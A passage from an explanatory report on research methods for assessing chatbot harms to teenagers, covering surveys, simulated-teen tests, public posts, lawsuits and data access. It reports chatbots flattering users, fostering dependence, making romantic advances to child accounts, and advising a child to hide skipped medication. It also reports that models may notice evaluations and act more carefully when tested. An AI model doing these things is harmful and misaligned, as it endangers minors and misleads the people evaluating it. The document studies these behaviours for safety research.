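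Satisfaction ratings can also mislead. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 91.7% found it helpful. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) notes that this may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to agree with people.

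### Forgetting and holding back

Robb and Mann asked whether teenagers had *ever* felt uncomfortable. A 17-year-old would have to think back over several years of conversations to answer. She might forget a slightly odd remark, blame the wrong app, or remember the chatbot raising a subject that she had raised herself. The answers are also slow to show improvement, because someone who had a bad experience at 14 will still say yes at 17.

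Asking about the past week reduces these errors but leaves few cases to study. If 1% of users had a bad experience in a given week, a survey of 758 users would include about eight of them.

Teenagers may also remember their chatbot conversations but choose not to report them. Most of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody, according to The Washington Times (2026). Disclosing this in an anonymous questionnaire is easier than telling a parent, but less so if a parent is sitting nearby.

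A technique called randomised response can protect such a teenager. Each participant flips a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A parent who glimpses a "yes" learns little from it. If 53% of participants say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 3% come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 6%. The coin flips also make the estimate less precise. With 1,000 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 12%.

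People may also use different words for the same behaviour. Explicit requests for emotional support were fairly uncommon in the keyboard data, and Maheux and colleagues suggest that some young people may cope with distress through role-play instead. A girl who acts out a rescue scene whenever she feels low might tick "emotional support" in a survey, even though nothing she typed would look like a request for help.

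### Tests by adults posing as children

Product tests avoid the problems of memory and reluctance because the testers record everything. No child takes part, so researchers seldom need parental permission or a full ethics review. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, for example, received an exemption from the ethics board at Boston Children's Hospital.

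The Youth AI Safety Institute used the launch of ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 as a natural experiment. Its testers gave ChatGPT the same prompts on the same kinds of account before the launch, in July and early August, and again afterward, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. The new version still refused explicit sexual role-play. But it failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it, and it fell below the Institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms.

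Tom Siegel, who led the tests, says in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that answers in a crisis had generally become shorter and better in substance. But when testers wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI's head of youth and families had said in August that the model should not claim to be a teenager's friend.

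OpenAI told NPR that it had serious concerns about the method. Its claim that the linked accounts were not yet active is disputed. That claim was about parental alerts and has no obvious bearing on the missed crisis referrals, since a chatbot can give a helpline number whether or not a parent's account is active.

The Institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. A new test account may therefore be a poor stand-in for a real teenager's account, and alerts may work better in practice than in tests. But a teenager can also open a new account during a crisis.

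The before-and-after comparison is also limited because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the same weeks, and chatbots often answer the same prompt differently on different days. OpenAI could separate these effects by running the old and new versions several times each on the same day.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes longer conversations with Character.AI in 2025. Adults working with the Heat Initiative, another child-safety group, set up accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. They chose ten popular characters for each child and talked to each for 15 minutes. They dropped the 24 characters that gave dull or repetitive answers and spent another 30 to 60 minutes with each of the remaining 26.

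In about 50 hours, the testers logged 669 harmful replies, or one every four and a half minutes:

| Type of reply | Number |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

A character playing a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old. Another told a 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she wasn't taking her antidepressants.

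The testers counted each reply separately, so one long romantic scene could add dozens to the total. They also raised sensitive subjects themselves in some conversations and spent the most time with the liveliest characters. The total of 669 is therefore a poor measure of what a typical child would have encountered in 50 hours, but it is good evidence that the product could behave this way on accounts registered to minors. The group published the full transcripts so that others could check its judgements.

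Character.AI had announced extra protections for teenagers in December 2024 and optional weekly activity reports for parents in March 2025. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for minors, so the results no longer described what it offered to users it knew were under 18.

### Tests by AI models posing as teenagers

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to play the teenager, which allowed them to run 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about subjects such as suicidal thoughts, medication and dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the teenager's messages, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked the chatbots' replies against 22 safety criteria. The team ran the scenarios once without special instructions and once with a prompt telling the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and needed particular care.

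The prompt lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Without it, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The failure rate on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the rate of failing to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A prompt can more easily get a chatbot to avoid romantic language than to notice indirect signs of risk.

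The researchers could also copy a conversation at a chosen point and continue each copy with a different reply from the teenager. In one copy she accepts the chatbot's refusal to diagnose her, and in another she keeps pressing. Without the special prompt, pushing back raised the chatbot's failure rate on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points. Turning down outside help raised its failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 points. Nobody could ethically run this experiment on real teenagers in distress, and logs of real conversations can't replace it because each one happens only once.

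The team's counting method makes the overall failure rates look high. The team counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's versions, of which there were about nine. A chatbot with an independent 6% chance of failing each version would fail at least one of nine about 43% of the time. The real versions share much of their text, so the effect is smaller, but probably still large. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, the failure rates without the prompt were 19.9% and 23.7%.

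### Why a test result is not a rate among children

A test shows how a chatbot responds once a situation has arisen. To learn how many children are affected, researchers also need to know how often the situation arises:

share of children who get a bad reply = share who get into the situation × share of those children who then get a bad reply

If 2% of a chatbot's teenage users hint at suicidal thoughts in a given month, and the chatbot misses the hint in 52% of cases, about 1% of its teenage users would have a hint missed that month. If only 0.2% hint at such thoughts, the figure would be about 0.1%. SAFE-Teen's scenarios can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because clinicians wrote them to cover serious problems rather than sampling them at random from teenagers' lives.

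Test designers also choose the words, the length of the conversation and the definition of failure. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes tests in which most chatbots gave crisis resources to simulated teenagers. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. The same chatbot could produce both results if one tester writes "I want to end it" and another asks a series of questions about pills.

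Short tests may make chatbots look safer than they are. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week in 2025 that companies find it harder to keep safeguards working as a single chat gets longer. Even SAFE-Teen stopped at 20 exchanges, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot for months will go far beyond that.

### Do the invented teenagers behave like real ones?

Mock and colleagues had four clinicians rate the realism of a few sample conversations. The teenager simulated by GPT-5.6 Terra was "very realistic" in seven of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other five. No teenagers checked the messages. Clinicians know how distressed teenagers talk in a consulting room, which may differ from how they type to a chatbot.

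Even real teenagers can be poor at predicting how they will use a chatbot. In an older project, *Participatory Development and Pilot Testing of an Adolescent Health Promotion Chatbot*, teenagers in focus groups made little small talk and struggled to think of questions. They made much more once they had the chatbot on their own phones with no researcher present. A simulated conversation in which a teenager raises her crisis immediately leaves out the small talk that might surround it in a real one.

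Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) warn in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that tests by adults can reflect how adults imagine young people use AI, and that researchers sometimes mistake play for distress. Researchers could check a simulator by mixing its messages with donated ones and asking teenagers which are real. If the teenagers could usually tell, the simulator would need more work.

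Chatbots may also behave differently when tested. AI developers have reported that the reasoning their models generate before answering sometimes includes remarks that the conversation looks like an evaluation. A chatbot that is more careful in such cases would look safer than it is. Mock and colleagues collected this reasoning from 14 of the 18 chatbots, so researchers could search it for such remarks and compare failure rates between conversations with and without them.

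Mock and colleagues reached the chatbots through APIs, the connections that software developers use. This could also make a chatbot look worse, because APIs can leave out safeguards that a company adds to its own app. Where a criterion applied, the AI judge's agreement with the majority of clinicians scored 0.66, with 1 being perfect, and that score is based on only 58 judgements. Small gaps between chatbots in the SAFE-Teen ranking therefore mean little.

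### What teenagers post in public

Blake and colleagues studied Character.AI's official community on Discord, a chat service where members talk in public channels. They collected 4,172 introductions, 2,088 of them from people who gave their ages as 13 to 17. They also analysed 148 other posts by members under 18. About a third of the introductions gave no age, so the share from people aged 13 to 17 could be anywhere from 50% to 83%, even if everyone who gave an age told the truth.

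The posts describe uses that few survey questions would have covered. Of the members under 18, 59% had created a character of their own. Some made characters to comfort them during exams or period pain, and others made cruel ones to argue with or to help them cry. Many wanted more violence in their stories and complained that filters blocked scenes such as a dragon's attack on a village.

They also complained that characters forced romance on them, including characters they had set up as siblings or foster fathers. ParentsTogether Action's testers met similar behaviour while posing as children. The same fault appeared with two very different methods, so it is more likely to be real and harder to dismiss as something the testers provoked.

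*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a darker picture, based on posts from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers searched Character.AI's forum for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", and had 5,535 posts after removing duplicates and deleted posts. An AI model picked out 497 that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, and the researchers kept 318 after reading them.

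In 60 of the 318 posts (18.9%), teenagers were frustrated that they couldn't cut down. Others described lost sleep, falling grades and neglected friends. One had spent 89 hours on screen in a week. Some stopped after making friends or starting a relationship. Posts like these give more direct evidence of harm, as this subject defines it, than chat logs do, because they describe teenagers' lives outside the chats, which the logs usually omit. But they rely on the teenagers' own judgment that the chatbot was to blame.

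Both teams studied Character.AI over overlapping periods, but one found mostly play and the other mostly compulsion because they sampled different posts. The first used an introductions channel, which invites people to name their favourite characters, while the second searched for "addict", which finds people who feel addicted. The 18.9% is a share of posts already chosen for their subject, so it can't be used to estimate how many teenagers have trouble stopping.

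Public posts leave out most users, since few teenagers write about their chatbot habits in a forum. Blake and colleagues say their sample may represent a vocal minority, and that members may have shared jokes more readily than serious problems. Researchers also miss posts that were removed before they collected the data. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which compares teenagers' and parents' accounts of AI companions, began with 2.45 million posts from Reddit's main forum for teenagers. Of these, 23.7% had been removed, and after further filtering only 45.6% remained. If moderators are quicker to remove posts about self-harm than posts about homework, the remaining posts will look more cheerful than the full set.

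### Using posts without asking their authors

American research rules protect private information, and a post that anyone can read usually isn't private. Namvarpour and colleagues' ethics board decided that their study did not involve human subjects. Blake and colleagues received approval from their university in Sydney, but the terms did not allow them to contact the teenagers.

The best argument for studying minors' posts without permission is that asking for it could do more harm than reading the posts. Researchers would have to write to hundreds of anonymous children, and seeking a parent's permission could reveal an account the teenager had kept secret. The posts are also already public, and many of the young people who wrote them wanted strangers to answer.

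A 14-year-old who asks other users how to quit a chatbot probably doesn't expect a professor to read her post, and she may not realise how much her posts reveal together. When a minor's post needed more context, Blake and colleagues sometimes looked through that person's other posts, characters and feature requests over a longer period. This can prevent a researcher from misreading a joke, but it also assembles a profile that the teenager never published in one place. About 15% of those aged 13 to 17 had mentioned mental health in their introductions.

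Quotation carries a further risk, because readers can trace a distinctive sentence to its author. Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrased every post and left out usernames. Blake and colleagues removed usernames and identifying details but printed many short remarks in quotation marks, some with the writer's age. Paraphrasing protects teenagers better, but it prevents other researchers from checking the original wording.

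Namvarpour and colleagues excluded posts that were already deleted when they collected their data, but a teenager might delete a post a month later. Researchers could check again just before publication and drop any posts that have since been deleted. With these precautions, it seems reasonable to study common themes across many public posts without asking for consent. A detailed account of one teenager would need much stronger justification, even if every sentence in it came from a public page.

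### Choosing a method for each question

| Question | Most suitable method |
|---|---|
| How many teenagers say a chatbot has pressured or upset them? | A survey of a representative sample |
| Will a chatbot flirt with a user who says she is 12? | A test with a simulated user |
| Did an update make replies to suicidal teenagers safer? | The same test before and after, repeated several times |
| Does a chatbot give way when a teenager keeps pressing? | Copied conversations that differ only in the teenager's reply |
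| What are teenagers doing that researchers haven't thought to ask about? | Public posts |
| What share of minors receive a dangerous reply in a given week? | None of these methods alone |

Researchers can also use the methods in sequence. They could turn the Discord complaints about foster-father characters who make advances into a survey question: "In the past month, has a character started a romantic scene that you didn't want?" Testers could then set up the same kind of character on several apps, using an account registered to a 14-year-old, and record on which apps the character still makes advances.

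## Can the records show that a chatbot caused harm?

Suppose the girl who told a chatbot about her lonely lunch sees much less of her classmates by the end of term. To find out whether the chatbot caused this, a researcher would need to know what would have happened that term if she hadn't used it, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Even a complete log can't show this, because it covers only the term in which she did use the chatbot.

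Researchers have to compare the girl with someone else, such as a classmate who doesn't use chatbots, or with herself at another time, and their conclusion is only as reliable as that comparison.

### Why users and non-users make a poor comparison

If a boy becomes depressed in January and starts talking to a chatbot every night in February, a survey in March would show that he is depressed and uses a chatbot heavily. It would show the same if the chatbot had made him depressed, so the survey alone can't distinguish harm from reverse causation, in which depression leads to chatbot use.

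A shared cause can produce the same pattern. If a girl moves to a new town where she knows nobody, she may feel lonelier and have more time for a chatbot. Her loneliness and her chatbot use would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

Selective use means that different teenagers choose different chatbots. In *I am here for you*, 284 young people aged 11 to 15 read two short conversations about a pupil whose ideas the group had ignored. One chatbot was affectionate and promised always to listen. The other was kind but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Those who preferred the affectionate one had more stress and anxiety, and worse relationships with family and friends, than those who preferred the other or liked both. Reading a few lines can't have damaged those relationships. If teenagers choose apps in the same way, companion apps will have unhappier users than homework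 assistants even if the apps do no harm.

Following people over time helps less than it might seem. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the second survey had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots may displace human company.

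However, all three of those measurements come from the second survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they had fewer friends to see. Heavy use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later, once the analysis accounted for earlier well-being and later use. The indirect link, through continued heavy use, was small. Initial use one standard deviation more intensive than average predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower by this route. Only 37% of the original participants returned, and those who left may have fared differently.

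### What one complete record can establish

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court in August 2025 over the death of their son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims.

In their original complaint, Adam's family alleged that ChatGPT "positioned itself as the only confidant who understood Adam" and helped him plan his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They said that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They called his death the predictable result of deliberate design choices.

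In a court filing that November, OpenAI replied that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* adds that OpenAI listed misuse and unauthorised use among the possible causes, and questioned whether anyone could attribute the death to a "cause" at all.

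OpenAI also says the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's selection.

Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot could mention suicide 1,275 times and recommend help in more than 100 of those messages. Someone with the full record could see what Adam wrote before each reply, what the chatbot answered, and whether its answers changed over the months. With the company's internal records, they could also find out what the company did after its system flagged him. That would be strong evidence about how the product behaved, regardless of what caused his death.

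The record is weaker evidence of cause. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out the chatbot as a cause of his death, because a dangerous reply may do most damage to someone already at risk. But a dangerous reply doesn't prove that he would have lived without it. A log is more persuasive if, for example, a boy writes that he will talk to a teacher tomorrow, the chatbot discourages him, and the next day he writes that he stayed silent because of its advice. The reply probably made a difference in that case, though he might have lost his nerve without it.

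A jury in a civil case can still reach a verdict, because it decides what is more likely than not and can hear from relatives, friends and doctors as well as read the chats. The verdict would concern one boy, so it wouldn't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

Counting the lawsuits doesn't settle that either. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes lawsuits over self-harm as well as suicide, so 33 isn't a count of deaths.

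Suppose a chatbot has 10 million teenage users, and 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 1,000 of its users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have told it about their despair. If the chatbot raised the rate by a fifth, there would be about 1,200 deaths, but no one could tell from a single log whether that user was one of the extra 200. A chatbot might also prevent some deaths, and those cases don't lead to lawsuits.

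### Following the same teenagers over time

Researchers could link each teenager's log to short, regular questionnaires about mood, sleep and friendships. They could then compare each teenager's weeks of heavy chatbot use with the same teenager's lighter weeks, which removes the influence of anything that doesn't change, such as family income. They could also see more clearly whether mood changes came before or after chatbot use. If a teenager's mood usually fell before they opened the app, it would be more likely that low mood led to chatbot use than the reverse.

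This design assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. A teenager's quarrel with her best friend on Monday could cause both a bad week and a long conversation with a chatbot. Health records could add hospital visits and diagnoses, which don't depend on her memory, but they would miss teenagers who never see a doctor.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used a different comparison, based on Reddit posts. The researchers estimated each person's probability of using a companion chatbot, and compared users with non-users who had similar probabilities. They then applied a method called difference-in-differences:

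estimated effect = change among users − change among non-users

Suppose distress appears in 10% of users' posts before they start using a chatbot and 16% afterwards, while the share rises from 9% to 12% among non-users. The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. Break-ups would violate this assumption if they led people both to download a companion app and to write sadder posts.

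In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call the results mixed. Several kinds of distress increased in the users' posts, but users interviewed for the same project described emotional support and a chance to practise social situations.

### Which trials with minors are ethical?

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to one of two chatbots at random. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so each group shows roughly what would have happened to the other if they had swapped chatbots. Researchers still have to assume that dropouts don't make the groups different and that few participants switch to another chatbot.

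A trial can rule out reverse causation only for what it assigns at random. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation and different ways of talking to a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but because their amount of use was not assigned, reverse causation could explain the link as easily as it could in a survey.

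A chatbot's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a companion chatbot or to word games for three weeks. That can show how the chatbot compares with word games, but a lonely teenager without a chatbot might have phoned a cousin or lain awake worrying instead.

It would be wrong to give lonely 13-year-olds a chatbot that researchers expect to make them dependent, just to see whether it does. An ethics board could more easily approve a trial that adds a protection to a product teenagers already use. Half the participants could get the protection immediately and the rest two months later. Everyone would keep the existing safeguards and have access to crisis support, and an independent group would stop the trial early if either group of participants was clearly doing worse.

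A company shouldn't withhold an obvious safety improvement, such as a repaired helpline link, from anyone. But the benefits of other settings are uncertain. Frequent reminders that a chatbot has no feelings might make a girl less dependent on it, or they might make a suicidal boy who has told nobody else stop talking to it. If nobody knows which effect is larger, giving the setting to every teenager at once is also an experiment, but without a comparison group the company can't tell whether the setting helped.

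Researchers can test new settings on simulated users first, as Mock and colleagues did with their safety prompt. A team planning a trial could then reject any version that gave more dangerous replies before a child used it.

Experiments carry even less risk when participants read conversations instead of confiding in a chatbot themselves. The university ethics board approved the study for *I am here for you*, which used this design. Participants rated their emotional closeness to the affectionate chatbot at 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.83 for the other chatbot. The conversations described the same problem at almost the same length, so the difference in style probably explains most of the gap. This is good evidence that style affects how close a young person feels to a chatbot, but not that it causes harm.

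The findings of a long trial can also be out of date by the time it ends. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) notes that findings about chatbots can become outdated within months because the chatbots change so quickly. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing a feature likely to outlast any one model, such as a limit on night-time use.

### Character.AI's restriction as a natural experiment

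Companies sometimes change a product for many users at once, which lets researchers compare people who were affected with people who weren't. For example, Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then ended their access to open-ended chat completely by 25 November.

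Researchers could compare users just under 18, who lost these chats, with users just over 18, who kept them. If sleep improved more among the younger group, the restriction might be the reason. They would have to assume that the two groups' sleep would otherwise have changed in the same way. Exams in late November and the holidays that follow may affect school pupils and university students differently, so it would be safer to include only people within a few months of their eighteenth birthday.

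The restriction also didn't stop every minor. Blake and colleagues note that users could easily sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still got in. Suppose the restriction ended the chats of 60% of registered 17-year-olds, and the whole group slept an average of six minutes longer a night relative to the 18-year-olds. If it had no effect on the sleep of the other 40%, those who stopped gained an average of 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 minutes. If many of them had moved to another companion app, the result would be weak evidence about the effect of not using one.

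Losing a companion may also have its own effects. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported stronger protection for minors but described sudden, total restrictions as harmful to people who relied on chatbots to cope. A study that ended at Christmas might find more distress even if most teenagers were better off by the following summer.

Do and colleagues looked for such reactions to 19 changes to AI companions, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% after a change, and the odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%. The second estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when a change removed something that sustained the relationship,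 such as a particular character or romantic role-play.

These results probably exaggerate the typical reaction. Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost their companion completely or there was documented evidence that the change had upset people. Those who posted in the two weeks after a change may also have been the angriest users rather than typical ones. The study's full list of 30 changes includes the Character.AI restriction, but the combined results don't show how minors reacted to it.

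Character.AI's own records would allow a better study, provided that nobody destroys the minors' accounts left out of its bankruptcy sale.

### The staged launch of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the company expected to finish within two weeks. During that time, researchers with access to OpenAI's data could have compared teenagers who already had the new version with those who did not yet have it.

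Two weeks might be enough to detect a change in late-night use, but is unlikely to be enough to detect a change in depression. The comparison also assumes that the order of the launch was unrelated to differences between users. If one country got the new version first, for example, its teenagers might have been on holiday while teenagers elsewhere were back at school. OpenAI also introduced study tools, content protections, break reminders and new alerts to parents together, so even if there were a clear improvement, researchers couldn't tell which of them had worked.

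A better comparison may be possible, because OpenAI places some users in the teenage version according to their estimated age. Users whose estimated ages fall just on either side of the cut-off should be very similar, yet they get different versions. Researchers would need the estimates, and would have to assume that nothing else changes at the cut-off. Many people near it would be young adults, so the result might not apply to 13-year-olds.

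When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, it promised to measure and publish what it learns, but its announcement contained no results on teenagers' well-being. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed a separate version for minors and asked for evidence that its protections work. The later tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute can't show whether teenagers were sleeping better or feeling less lonely. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of whether ChatGPT for Teens or Character.AI's restriction improved minors' lives.

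### How many teenagers would a study need?

Even a well-designed study can be too small to detect a rare harm. Suppose 10 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year without a certain chatbot feature, and 12 in 100,000 with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

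n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In the formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00012, the formula gives about 4.3 million people per group. The two groups together would include 8.6 million teenagers, roughly two in five Americans aged 13 to 17.

In a study of that size, we would expect about 432 deaths in one group and 518 in the other. The difference is 86, but chance alone would typically move it up or down by about 31. To be detected reliably, the real difference has to be about 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times this chance variation. If the feature caused one extra death per 100,000 people instead of two, each group would need about 16.5 million people.

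Researchers therefore usually study commoner outcomes. Each row below shows a rise of one-fifth, and the starting rates are illustrative:

| Outcome in a year | Rate without the feature | Rate with the feature | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million |
| Hospital visit for self-harm | 300 per 100,000 | 360 per 100,000 | 143,000 |
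| High score on a depression questionnaire | 20% | 24% | 1,700 |

A university could recruit 3,400 teenagers for the last of these studies. The second study would probably need a large health system or a chatbot company.

A more common outcome may not move in the same direction as the rare one, though researchers who choose it have to assume that it does. An affectionate chatbot could make thousands of lonely teenagers feel slightly better and encourage a handful to hurt themselves. The users' average depression score would improve, and a study of 3,400 people might not include any of the handful. Questionnaires can also miss a change in behaviour, for instance if a boy feels no worse but stops telling his parents when he is in danger.

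Case-control studies can investigate deaths with far fewer people. Researchers start with teenagers who have died and compare their logs with those of similar teenagers who are alive. Suppose a chatbot had discouraged seeking help in the logs of 40% of 200 teenagers who died, and in those of 25% of 800 living teenagers of the same age, sex and history of depression. The odds of having been discouraged would be 2 to 3 among those who died, twice the odds of 1 to 3 among the living.

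This comparison needs logs from bereaved families or from companies. Even with those logs, reverse causation could distort it, because teenagers who are closer to suicide may write messages that draw worse replies. Researchers could partly deal with this by comparing teenagers who wrote similar messages but received different replies.

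## What did researchers get from social media companies?

Researchers have asked social media companies for data for well over a decade, and chatbot companies may respond similarly. Some social media companies have shared data voluntarily, through schemes they could close at any time. Since 2023, EU law has also required the largest platforms to share some data with researchers.

Public data is data anyone can see, such as a video on a public account. Non-public data includes private messages, records of which videos appeared on each user's screen, and the results of a company's own experiments.

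### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app that about 270,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about users' friends as well, so Kogan's company obtained data on up to 87 million people, roughly 320 for every person who had agreed. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Newspapers exposed this in March 2018 and put the number of people affected at about 50 million. Facebook gave the figure of up to 87 million in April.

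That same month, Facebook announced a research partnership later known as Social Science One. The political scientist Gary King and the law professor Nathaniel Persily would run it, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would have no power to block publication. The first large dataset was to show which web links people shared on Facebook and what kinds of people saw them.

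Facebook's data on links reached researchers only in February 2020, and by then the funders had threatened to pull out. Facebook had spent much of the delay on privacy, and it added random error to the counts to protect individuals. Few social scientists had ever had a dataset so large. It covered about 38 million links, with figures by country, age and sex, and by political leaning for Americans.

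In September 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the data Facebook had given researchers with the company's published report on its most viewed posts, and the numbers didn't match. Facebook then admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leaning it couldn't determine. Suppose 10% of users with a clear leaning shared a false story and 2% of the others did. If the two groups were the same size, the true rate would be 6%, but the data would show 10%.

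Researchers had worked with these figures for a year and a half. Nothing in the dataset showed who was missing, so studying it more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had published a second set of figures for another purpose. Persily later drafted a proposal for a law that would force American platforms to share data with researchers.

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, allowed much deeper access for a study of the 2020 American election. Outside academics worked with Meta's staff to design experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual algorithm's order. Over three months, this changed what they saw but had little measurable effect on their political attitudes.

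No outsider could have run that experiment without the company. But the academics couldn't handle the raw data themselves, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 another team pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation. The comparison might therefore have come out differently under the usual algorithm.

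### The end of free access to public posts

From January 2021, Twitter gave approved academics free access to its whole archive of public tweets, up to 10 million a month. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) dates the end of this free access to 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and before he renamed it X. In November 2023, Reuters reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies of the platform. Some researchers had been following the same subject for years and lost the later part of their data.

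In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a free tool that showed journalists and researchers how often people liked, shared or commented on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Journalists had used it to publish daily lists of Facebook's most popular posts, which embarrassed the company. Meta's replacement, the Content Library, also shows how many times people viewed a post, but researchers have to apply to use it, and most commercial news organisations don't qualify.

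Researchers would not have learned much about a particular child from either service. They could have counted public posts about extreme dieting, but they could not have found out whether a 14-year-old had seen those posts or what happened to her afterwards.

### Instagram data on young people

Meta came closer to addressing that question in January 2024, when it announced a pilot with the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit. Up to seven research teams were to recruit their own participants for studies of teenagers' and young adults' well-being. Participants would agree to share up to six months of their Instagram data, such as time spent on the app, number of accounts followed and settings used. Experts would review each study's plan before anyone knew the results, so that neither Meta nor a journal could suppress an unwelcome finding.

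The pilot excluded the content of posts, comments and messages. A researcher could learn that a girl used Instagram for two hours after midnight, but not whether she was watching dance routines or reading about self-harm. This protects her privacy and that of the friends who write to her, but it also prevents researchers from answering many of the questions that matter most to parents. It is unclear what the pilot has delivered so far.

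Born in Bradford, a long-running study of children's health in northern England, has the same gap. In the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026), Megan Wood, one of the study's researchers, complains that children are asked how long they spend online, which doesn't show what they see there.

### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some of this voluntary sharing a legal duty. It applies most strictly to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, this group has included ChatGPT since August 2026. Article 40 requires these services to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers such as the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on minors, public health or mental well-being.

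Two paragraphs of the article matter most here:

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public | Non-public |
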